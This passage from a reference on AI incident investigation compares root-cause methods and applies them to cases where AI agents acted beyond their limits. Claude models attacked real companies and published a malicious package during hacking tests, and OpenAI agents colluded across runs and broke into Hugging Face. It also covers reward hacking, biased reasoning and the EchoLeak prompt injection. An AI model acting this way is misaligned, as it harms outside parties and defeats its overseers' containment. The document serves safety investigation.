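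Overlapping faults also weaken the usual test of removing a cause to see whether the effect disappears. When Anthropic reversed the corrupting change on 2 September, the other two faults were still active. An investigator who expected a single cause could have seen the complaints continue and wrongly concluded that the change was not a cause.

Anthropic isolated the faults in different ways. The corruption fault left a recognisable trace, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. For the compiler fault, engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on Google's AI chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. Anthropic describes how it fixed the routing fault but not how it found it, though it says specific examples from users helped isolate all three faults. It could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.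 Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, ten minutes before announcing that the company had identified the root causes.

Five whys suits the compiler fault fairly well:

1. Why did Haiku 3.5 give poor answers? The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration.
2. Why? A fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.
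3. Why had this not caused trouble earlier? A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 had been hiding it.
4. Why did the workaround stop hiding it? Engineers removed it in August.
5. Why did they remove it? They believed they had fixed the root cause of the December problem, a mismatch between calculations at different levels of precision.

The mismatch was real, and the engineers had reproduced it in a small standalone program. But another fault could produce the same symptom, and the workaround had been protecting against both. The team was confident that it had found a single root cause, so it removed a safeguard it still needed.

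The delay in noticing the decline has no such chain, because several conditions contributed at once. A fishbone diagram of it would include at least these entries:

- Evaluations: Anthropic relied on noisy tests, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still pass.
- Live systems: Anthropic did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers were using, where the routing fault lay.
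- Access to evidence: privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- Change records: staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes.

A rough calculation shows how easily a benchmark could miss the problem. On a 500-question test where a model normally scores 70 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points. The routing fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of answers, so even if it had ruined all of them, it would have lowered the score by just over half a point.

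### When linear methods work

Linear methods work best when investigators can reproduce the fault, separate the components involved and check each causal link, and when only a few steps connect the fault to the harm. Anthropic's faults mostly met these conditions. The router, server settings and compiler were separate components, engineers could reverse a change to one without changing the others, and each fault led to poor answers within a step or two.

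AI systems seem most likely to fail the reproduction condition. tianpan.co's *The postmortem with no root cause* (2026) argues that when the same input succeeds on one run and fails on the next, there is no deterministic chain to trace back. The final answer becomes "the model sampled a bad token", which is true but doesn't identify anything to fix. This is a fair warning against stopping at that answer, but the argument goes too far as a general rule. With Anthropic's compiler fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools changed the behaviour, but the engineers still found a setup that reproduced the error reliably. Where no such setup exists, an investigator can compare failure rates, for example by running a prompt a thousand times with a suspected cause and a thousand times without it.

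Separate components are harder to find inside a model. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to make GPT-4o too flattering. A fault tree could join these changes at an AND gate, but investigators would have to retrain the model with different combinations of them to test that gate. Similarly, a causal link such as "the agent misunderstood the request" only renames the behaviour unless an experiment supports it.

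The main difficulty in the Hugging Face case is the distance between the fault and the harm. A fault tree could represent the last stage well, with a flaw in the package server, stolen credentials and missing isolation. But the events between the first note in May and the break-in in July also involved training, alerts and the judgement of several teams. Those people were responding to one another and to what they could see, which a fault tree can't show well.

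### What hospitals found

Health services borrowed root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the best-documented complaints about it come from health services. Card argues that hospitals should stop using five whys for incident analysis. In his example, a patient received someone else's medicine. One credible chain of causes leads from an unchecked wristband to a broken wristband printer, and then to the printer's poor design. Another ends with managers who did not regard printers as important to safety when they bought them. In a third, two patients with similar names shared a room because an infection had left the ward short of nurses, and the final cause is a culture of "just get the job done".

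A full tree of the same incident had 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, of which five whys would pick out one or perhaps two. Card also sees no reason to assume the most distant cause is the best place to act. A system that won't release a medicine until someone scans the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer.

Card demonstrated this on one case and did not test how much real teams disagree. The count also treats all 75 causes as equally worth fixing. But the central objection follows from the procedure itself, since a single chain leaves out every other branch. This objection applies much less to the other linear methods, and Card recommends fishbone diagrams and causal trees as alternatives.

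In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) criticise the practice more broadly. They describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and the double check had failed, and the hospital responded with measures such as a new protocol, training and a poster. A year later, another surgeon there put the wrong lens in another patient. Although they still call the approach promising, they list eight problems with it, including that the name "root cause analysis" suggests a single cause, that local investigators lack specialist training, and that teams stop at a cause convenient to everyone.

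The 2015 framework for serious incidents in England's National Health Service (NHS) recommended root-cause analysis, according to *How were patient safety incidents responded to*. Its replacement arrived in August 2022 and became mandatory for NHS trusts from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, 2026). NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) tells investigators to explore several interacting factors instead of looking for one root cause, and to study how staff ordinarily work as well as what happened on the day. Where earlier investigations have already explained a type of incident, it advises working on improvements instead of investigating again.

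NHS England says that root-cause analysis has consistently failed to deliver enough benefit, but it cites the paper by Peerally and colleagues for this, so this change is not independent evidence against the method. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, reported in October 2025 that staff liked the new framework but needed more resources and support to apply it consistently (*Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*). That finding does not show whether patients are safer. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, a comparison of NHS investigation reports, cites a review of mental health care that found little research connecting investigations to improvements that reduce harm.

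Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that the fault lies in how people practise it. NHS England partly agrees, saying that the method's designers meant it to examine whole systems. Many of the problems that Peerally and colleagues describe, such as tight deadlines and a lack of independence, would also damage an investigation that used a more sophisticated method. Checking each causal link, training investigators and allowing more time would improve practice, but five whys would still follow only one chain of causes. *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2022) restricts the tool to "a very superficial review of a simple problem". An investigator can still use it to extend one branch of a fault tree, as long as the other branches get the same attention.

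## Testing for causes inside the model

A diagram of causes for an AI incident often has "the model misbehaved" at the end of one branch, which nobody can act on. The investigator has to turn it into specific hypotheses, such as a misleading instruction or a flaw in training, and test each one. It makes sense to start with the quicker tests, because replaying a recorded run takes far less time and compute than retraining a model.

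### Sorting the possible causes

The framework by Ezell and colleagues helps at this stage because it links each kind of cause to the records needed to test it.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, change logs, training documentation |
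| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent came across | User prompts, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

An agent's actions and written reasoning can also help with the other two kinds. The framework uses "cognitive error" as a label for observable behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

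One of the paper's examples is EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. As in the earlier example of a hostile web page, the planted text was a contextual factor and weak screening was a system factor, here affecting both incoming text and outgoing data. The cognitive error is unclear from the public advisories. The model may have mistaken the hidden commands for its user's requests, or it may have told them apart and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

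The answer affects the remedy. Marking untrusted text more clearly might help a model that confuses the two, but would probably do little for one that complies regardless. Anthropic similarly says on its Alignment Science Blog that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway.

These records may not exist by the time someone wants them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing.

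### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic's assessment of its four break-ins shows what these tests look like in practice. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts wrongly said that there was no internet access, and none of them said which systems were in scope. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth:

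- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation.
- An internal research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
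- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident, which its first search missed.

### Choosing a step and replaying it

The Mythos 5 transcript contains nearly 1,900 actions, so an investigator first has to decide where to start a replay. Researchers have tried to automate this choice for multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 such systems. Each log is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The paper's best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

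*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having a model predict whether the task would have succeeded if a given step had been corrected. This method found the decisive step in about 47 per cent of logs from automatically generated systems and 29 per cent of logs from hand-built ones. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark covers ordinary task failures, and an incident may have no single decisive step. For now, such a tool is more useful for choosing a few places to start a replay than for identifying the cause.

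To replay an incident, the investigator cuts the transcript at a chosen point, gives it to the same version of the model and lets the model continue from there many times. Another model usually has to simulate the websites and servers that the original run reached.

Replays show whether the recorded behaviour was typical. The internal research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks in the transcript, because when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 more actions. If a model that continues once tends to keep going, the attack could have lasted much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

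A replay includes everything the model did before the cut, and some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing a pattern already in the transcript. So a high rate in replays doesn't measure how often the model would get into that situation by itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that started from scratch, with 150 runs per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of its runs, against 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

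These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the automated auditor running the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A safe test of an attack also has to be a simulation, so the model's statements that nothing around it is real are correct, and it is hard to design a test that avoids this problem.

### Changing one factor at a time

In a counterfactual run, the investigator changes one thing in the recorded situation and compares the results with unchanged replays. Anthropic did this for all three incidents.

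| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the signs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope just before the next action | It stopped in 90% of runs, against 0% without a reminder |
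| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty | It gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of runs, almost always only to read data |
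| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted |

The incidents look alike from the outside, but the models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so further proof made no difference, while a clear statement about permission did. For the internal research model, adding a way to quit made the most difference. Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. When it was about to commit to its plan, added signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before.

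Every test that adds text needs a control, because the addition itself can alter behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a sentence saying that the company was real into the internal model's reasoning, the model stood down every time. It stood down 14 per cent of the time with a neutral sentence in the same place, and 5.5 per cent of the time with nothing inserted, so part of any such effect may come from the interruption.

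### How many runs are enough

The rarer a behaviour is, the more runs investigators need to observe it. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, they need about 300 runs at the 1 per cent rate discussed earlier, but only 53 at a rate of 5.5 per cent.

Comparing two conditions takes more care. Suppose a behaviour appears in 12 of 200 runs with a suspected factor and in 2 of 200 without it. The rates are 6 and 1 per cent, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.01 × 0.99/200), or about 1.8 points. An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 1.4 to 8.6 points.

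The factor probably matters, but its effect could be quite small or fairly large. The formula is rough when one group has only two cases, so an exact test is a useful check. If the factor made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 90 experiments.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but 200 replays from one point in one transcript all sample a single situation. Anthropic notes that repeated samples from the same actions correlate so strongly that more of them add little precision. Spreading the runs across more starting points and more transcripts is usually better.

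Trying many changes also produces false leads. An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant factors, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false alarm. The investigator should therefore retest any factor that seems to have an effect, using fresh runs.

Anthropic used language models to grade most of its results and could not check all the grades by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will often make a similar error in both.

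If the difference is solid, the investigator in the example would know that the factor makes this model misbehave more often in this situation. But they couldn't tell from the runs why training produced a model that responds this way, or which training data to change.

### Asking the model

The investigator can also pause a replay and ask the model what it is doing. Anthropic did this at many points in each transcript, and the results were revealing but messy.

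Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure was near zero by the time it published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, and in 27 per cent when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite acknowledging some chance of harm, it took this back in 56 per cent of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 per cent.

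Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company in 89 per cent of answers and claimed to have authorisation in 75 per cent. But when Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. When Anthropic suggested to the internal research model that it had weighed the evidence unfairly, it accepted at least part of the criticism in every answer and all of it in 60 per cent. Both questions were leading, so these figures may partly measure the models' tendency to agree with a critic.

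A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence because the same training and transcript shaped both the explanation and the behaviour. The model may not have access to what caused its actions, and the wording of a question can change the answer. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements.

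Even so, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems like more trust than they deserve, given Anthropic's own correction. It is safer to use the model's account as a source of hypotheses to test in counterfactual runs.

Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into text, to avoid relying only on what the model wrote. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), a tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support for conclusions it reached by other means.

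### Anthropic's two diagnoses

Anthropic concluded that the models showed "biased reasoning" (reading evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions) and "recklessness" (continuing to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm).

The main evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each piece of information the model had received from its tools, alone, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of these items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 per cent of them that way. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66 per cent in isolation and 31 per cent while it was testing whether the internet was real.

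The gap is large, but bias may not explain all of it. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each item looked real, while Mythos 5 had not been asked. Mythos 5 had also been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt what it saw. Showing the fresh copies that prompt along with each item would help separate the effect of a misleading instruction from that of bias.

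The counterfactual runs show which changes affected the behaviour and which did not, so the diagnoses do more than relabel bad behaviour. The runs do not show how the models came to act this way.

### Searching the training record

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the scoring rewarded a bad behavior, the records of those attempts may show it. An investigator can run a classifier over these records to find examples, then check whether the behavior became more common during training and whether attempts with it scored higher than other attempts at the same task.

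Anthropic searched its training runs for attempts in which a model acknowledged a rule and then justified not following it. For Mythos 5, the share of such attempts was 3.4 per cent early in training, 1.7 per cent in the middle and 2.0 per cent late. These were mild cases, such as breaking a rule because the tests would not check it. Since the share did not rise overall, Anthropic infers that the training tasks did not directly encourage this behaviour.

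That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a classifier that looks for mild cases could miss the kind that matters. Anthropic also found that in about 0.025 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These cases were concentrated in certain computer-use tasks. Some of those tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable, much as in the later incidents. The resemblance suggests a link, but nobody has shown that these tasks caused the later behaviour.

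Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, slightly better than Opus 4.7, at about 4.5. Yet in the simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions nearly four times as often as Opus 4.7. The score therefore doesn't capture well whatever made Mythos 5 stand out. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

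### Retraining without the suspected cause

The most direct way to test whether training data caused a behaviour is an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without the suspected data and checks whether the behaviour disappears. This is also the most expensive test, so a developer may repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model.

Developers can also run the test in reverse, by adding the suspected cause. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. In another experiment, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning.

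These experiments show that training can produce or reduce such behaviour, but not that reward hacking caused the Claude incidents or the real attack on Hugging Face, which involved another company's models. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so a thousand tests of one retrained model measure that model precisely but count as only one trial of the training change.

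### Misconfigured access or misaligned models

A simpler explanation for the Claude incidents is that somebody left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, says organisations should ["stop treating the model itself as the primary security boundary"](SC Media).

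The access explanation and the behaviour explanation are compatible. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would misuse it. Closing the connection would have prevented the harm, and using a different model might have too. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every run, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23 per cent. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the equivalent point in the internal research model's transcript, so changing the model would have been a much less dependable fix than isolating the tests.

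Another case shows why isolation isn't enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain the incident. In the same post, Anthropic attributes its own incidents to both a failure of operational security and the models' behaviour.

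The two causes also call for different follow-up, because a misconfiguration affects the environments that share it, while a model's tendencies are present in every product that uses it. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are running.

### What outside investigators would need

On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a list of questions for such inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, some of the questions concern the behaviour itself:

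- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people, and did copies of the model work together?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

Others concern its origins:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
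- Would the developer's planned remedies reliably deal with the underlying causes?

METR says that outside researchers need to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations to answer these questions. They also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. Ablations would allow a more thorough inquiry. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

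An outside team without access to training can replay an incident and vary the conditions, but it has to rely on the developer's account of where the behaviour came from. METR's inquiry at OpenAI had this limitation because the inquiry's terms excluded training.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four Claude incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. As of 23 November 2026, METR's index of publications listed no report on the incidents. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is separate work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Until METR publishes its findings, the diagnoses rest on Anthropic's own analysis, although anyone can examine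 the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released.

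## Analysing the whole organisation with CAST

Replaying a transcript can help explain why an agent broke into a company's servers, but not why staff who had seen warnings let the test go on. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for answering the second kind of question. The investigator diagrams who or what controls what, then asks why each person, team and device in the diagram acted as it did.

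### Accidents as inadequate control

CAST is an investigation method based on STAMP, the accident model Leveson set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. In STAMP, a system is safe while its behaviour stays within limits called safety constraints. One constraint might be that the pressure in a reactor never exceeds a given value.

Controllers keep the system within those limits. A controller can be a person, a piece of software or a department. It gives commands, receives feedback, and relies on a picture of the system's current state, which Leveson calls a process model. An accident happens when the controllers' commands don't keep the system within its limits, often because feedback is missing, late or wrong and a controller's process model no longer matches the system's actual state.

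This can happen while every safety device works. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when an unexpected reaction began to produce gas. A protection system closed the outlet, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. That also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

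The operators turned up the heat during the restart because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. This looks reckless in hindsight, but their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone also believed the liquid they were heating couldn't react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst was later changed in its composition and nobody tested it again.

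STAMP still counts broken parts among the causes of accidents, and in the Hugging Face case the agents did exploit flaws in OpenAI's package server. But they didn't need a flaw to set up the first message board. OpenAI says it gave its agents shared credentials to fetch software, and that the agents used them to leave each other notes. As METR understands it, the server software isn't explicitly designed to keep users apart. The server could therefore work normally while agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged messages.

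### The five parts of CAST

Leveson's 2019 handbook divides a CAST investigation into five parts:

1. Assemble the basic information: the losses, the hazards, the safety constraints and the events.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Analyse each controller's part in the loss.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole.
5. Recommend changes.

In the third part, the investigator asks what the controller was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, what feedback it had, how it understood the system, and what in the context made its action seem reasonable. Investigators who are looking for a culprit tend to skip the question about context.

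MIT summarises a CAST analysis of an incident involving a patient's laboratory tests. The causes ranged from poor coordination between departments to economic pressure and weak regulation. The analysts recommended dozens of changes beyond those made after the first investigation. This shows that analysts using CAST find more to change, but it is not evidence that fewer accidents follow.

### Carnegie Mellon's study of AI incidents

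In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 100 cases from the public AI Incident Database. They focused on cases in which AI played a meaningful role and somebody suffered, or nearly suffered, tangible harm.

Walsh and Schulker found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These came mainly from AI systems that move, and the usual hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance. People lost freedom, income or benefits mainly through systems that support decisions in social services, courts and workplaces. They conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe commands that lead to them may be. If so, an AI investigator can borrow much of the first part of CAST from other fields. But a public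 database leaves out incidents that never became public, so the counts may not reflect how common each loss is.

They then applied all five parts of CAST to one case, the model described earlier that used past spending to decide which patients should get extra care. The model automatically enrolled patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. The safety constraint was that the system must enrol high-risk patients.

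The control structure had four controllers: the hospital's administrators, the engineers who built the model, the model itself and the doctors.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved the model | They couldn't see how it worked and had no feedback on its results |
| Engineers | Used spending as the measure of need | They had no better measure, knew little of the medical and social context, and had no feedback either |
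| Model | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It was predicting future claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Did not enrol those patients either | They trusted the model, and their own decisions showed a similar bias |

Across the whole structure, Walsh and Schulker found that nobody was getting feedback on how well the model worked in use. Doctors and administrators knew things about patients that could have improved the design, but had no part in it. The recommendations include predicting something other than spending (such as the number of chronic conditions), publishing anonymised results, and having the model advise or audit doctors instead of enrolling patients itself. Walsh and Schulker point out that the last of these would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

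An engineer who looked only at the model would probably have replaced the measure and stopped. The feedback would still have been missing, and a second bad measure could have gone unnoticed for just as long. The slides cite no interviews, though, so "trusted the model" is a plausible reading of the doctors' behaviour rather than something they are known to have said. Walsh and Schulker also didn't test whether their recommendations help.

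### Applying CAST to the Hugging Face break-in

The analysis below is this reference's own, and neither OpenAI nor METR has endorsed it. It relies only on published facts. Most of the facts about decisions inside OpenAI come from the company's technical report, and METR did not check them.

**Basic information.** The loss was that outsiders' agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and took private data. The hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test. Three safety constraints would have prevented the loss:

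- Agents in these tests cannot reach systems outside their own environment.
- Agents in separate runs cannot communicate.
- When evidence shows that agents have broken either limit, staff stop the runs until both limits hold again.

OpenAI intended the first two. The third is an assumption about what a safe organisation would require, and OpenAI may have had no such rule.

**Control structure.** OpenAI has not published a full account of who was responsible for what, so some of these entries are inferred from what such teams usually do.

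| Controller | Responsibility | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Solve the task inside the environment | Actions through tools | Results from tools and, in training, a score |
| Shared research services, such as the package server | Supply software without direct access to public sites | Grant or refuse requests | Requests from agents |
| Evaluation staff | Design tests, choose safeguards and run tests safely | Start, change or stop a run | Scores, transcripts and alerts |
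| On-call responders | Investigate alerts and contain threats | Advise on stopping runs, shut down servers, revoke access | Alerts and logs |
| Security leadership | Make sure that detection and response work | Set rules and priorities | Reports from responders |
| Company management | Decide which models to build and how much risk to accept | Policies, budgets and pauses | Reports from research, safety and security |
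| Outside parties | Protect their own systems, fix their software or oversee developers | Block access, issue fixes, demand information | Their own logs and what OpenAI tells them |

**Each controller's part.** The agents had to exploit known flaws in practice targets, and many of them couldn't. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles by unintended routes. In one training run that contributed to the main model, probing for such routes became more common over time.

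The agents were also wrong about how the test was scored. METR found that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

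The package server was partly a safety measure, because agents could use it instead of contacting public sites directly. But it also connected environments that OpenAI wanted to keep separate. OpenAI doesn't say which team ran the server or whether anyone routinely looked at what agents wrote to it.

Evaluation staff switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products because the test was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Isolation therefore had to provide protection that normally comes from several safeguards. OpenAI later found that its product's system prompt and surrounding software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Staff also had little automatic feedback about the agents' reasoning, because OpenAI had focused that monitoring on internal coding rather than research runs. An internal team saw the message board and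 some forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say which team it was or what the team concluded.

On 27 June, the on-call responders traced the network scanning to ExploitGym and learned of the message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They may have advised this because they were looking for an intruder, and a test designed to produce attacks seemed to explain everything. But finding the source of the scanning didn't establish whether the agents were still contained. The responders don't seem to have discovered that day that agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June.

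When the server broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They probably thought they were dealing with a security flaw in the server, and the response suited that view well. OpenAI repaired the server and withdrew the shared credentials from new runs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

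If the leaders had pictured many persistent agents sharing what they learned, closing one route would have looked inadequate. On 8 July, agents set up a new board using only the permissions they needed to install software.

OpenAI's management had approved, or at least allowed, a research model trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, which are both useful in long tasks. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees safety. It says its safety governance processes have covered the investigation and the remedies, but it doesn't say whether either body heard about the message board before 20 July.

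Nobody outside OpenAI could stop the tests. Hugging Face could block the attackers but didn't know whose they were. The maker of the server software could fix only the flaws it knew about, and California's law didn't require a report of the break-in, let alone of the notes in May. State officials became involved after the harm. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out.

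The published record leaves these questions open:

- Who received the advice on 27 June, and who decided to let the run continue?
- How many similar alerts from hacking tests had turned out to be harmless?
- Did the responders know what the internal team had seen in May?
- Where did the responders record the message board, and who read that record?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and what evidence did they ask for?
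- Did deadlines affect either decision?

**Flaws in the structure.** One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but the leaders still didn't know about it in July. Either the organisation had no reliable route for this information or the route failed. Answering the open questions would show which.

It is also unclear whose job it was to decide whether the agents were still contained. Security staff normally look for intruders, and evaluation staff look for invalid scores. Agents cooperating across separate runs aren't clearly the responsibility of either group, and OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit its traditional incident categories.

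The restart came after a known flaw was repaired, but agents in separate runs could still communicate. Nothing published suggests that anyone checked for this before the restart.

Finally, the model changed faster than the controls around it. OpenAI trained a model to be highly persistent, but its report describes no new test of whether the environment could contain it. At Moerdijk, Shell similarly changed the catalyst without repeating the tests that had shown it to be safe.

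These recommendations follow from the flaws above. OpenAI's plan overlaps with some of them, particularly on what triggers escalation and who may pause or restart a run.

- Stop a run whenever agents break out of their environment or communicate across runs, even if the test seems to explain the behaviour.
- Before a restart, have someone outside the evaluation team confirm that each constraint holds, by trying to break it with the model that staff are about to test.
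- Keep one record of unusual agent behaviour, and have responders search it before they close an alert.
- Test the isolation again whenever a new model is more capable or more persistent.
- Give agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible.

The first rule would be burdensome if harmless breaches are common, which is one reason to find out how many false alarms the responders were getting.

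### What five whys would have found

An investigator could give the same facts to a five-whys team and get this chain:

1. Why did agents break into Hugging Face? They had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.
2. Why could they reach it? They exploited an unknown flaw in the package server.
3. Why could they attack the server? Their environment relied on it for software.
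4. Why did OpenAI set it up that way? Agents needed software, and OpenAI didn't want them to contact public sites directly.
5. Why did that seem safe enough? OpenAI's controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, which didn't include agents this capable.

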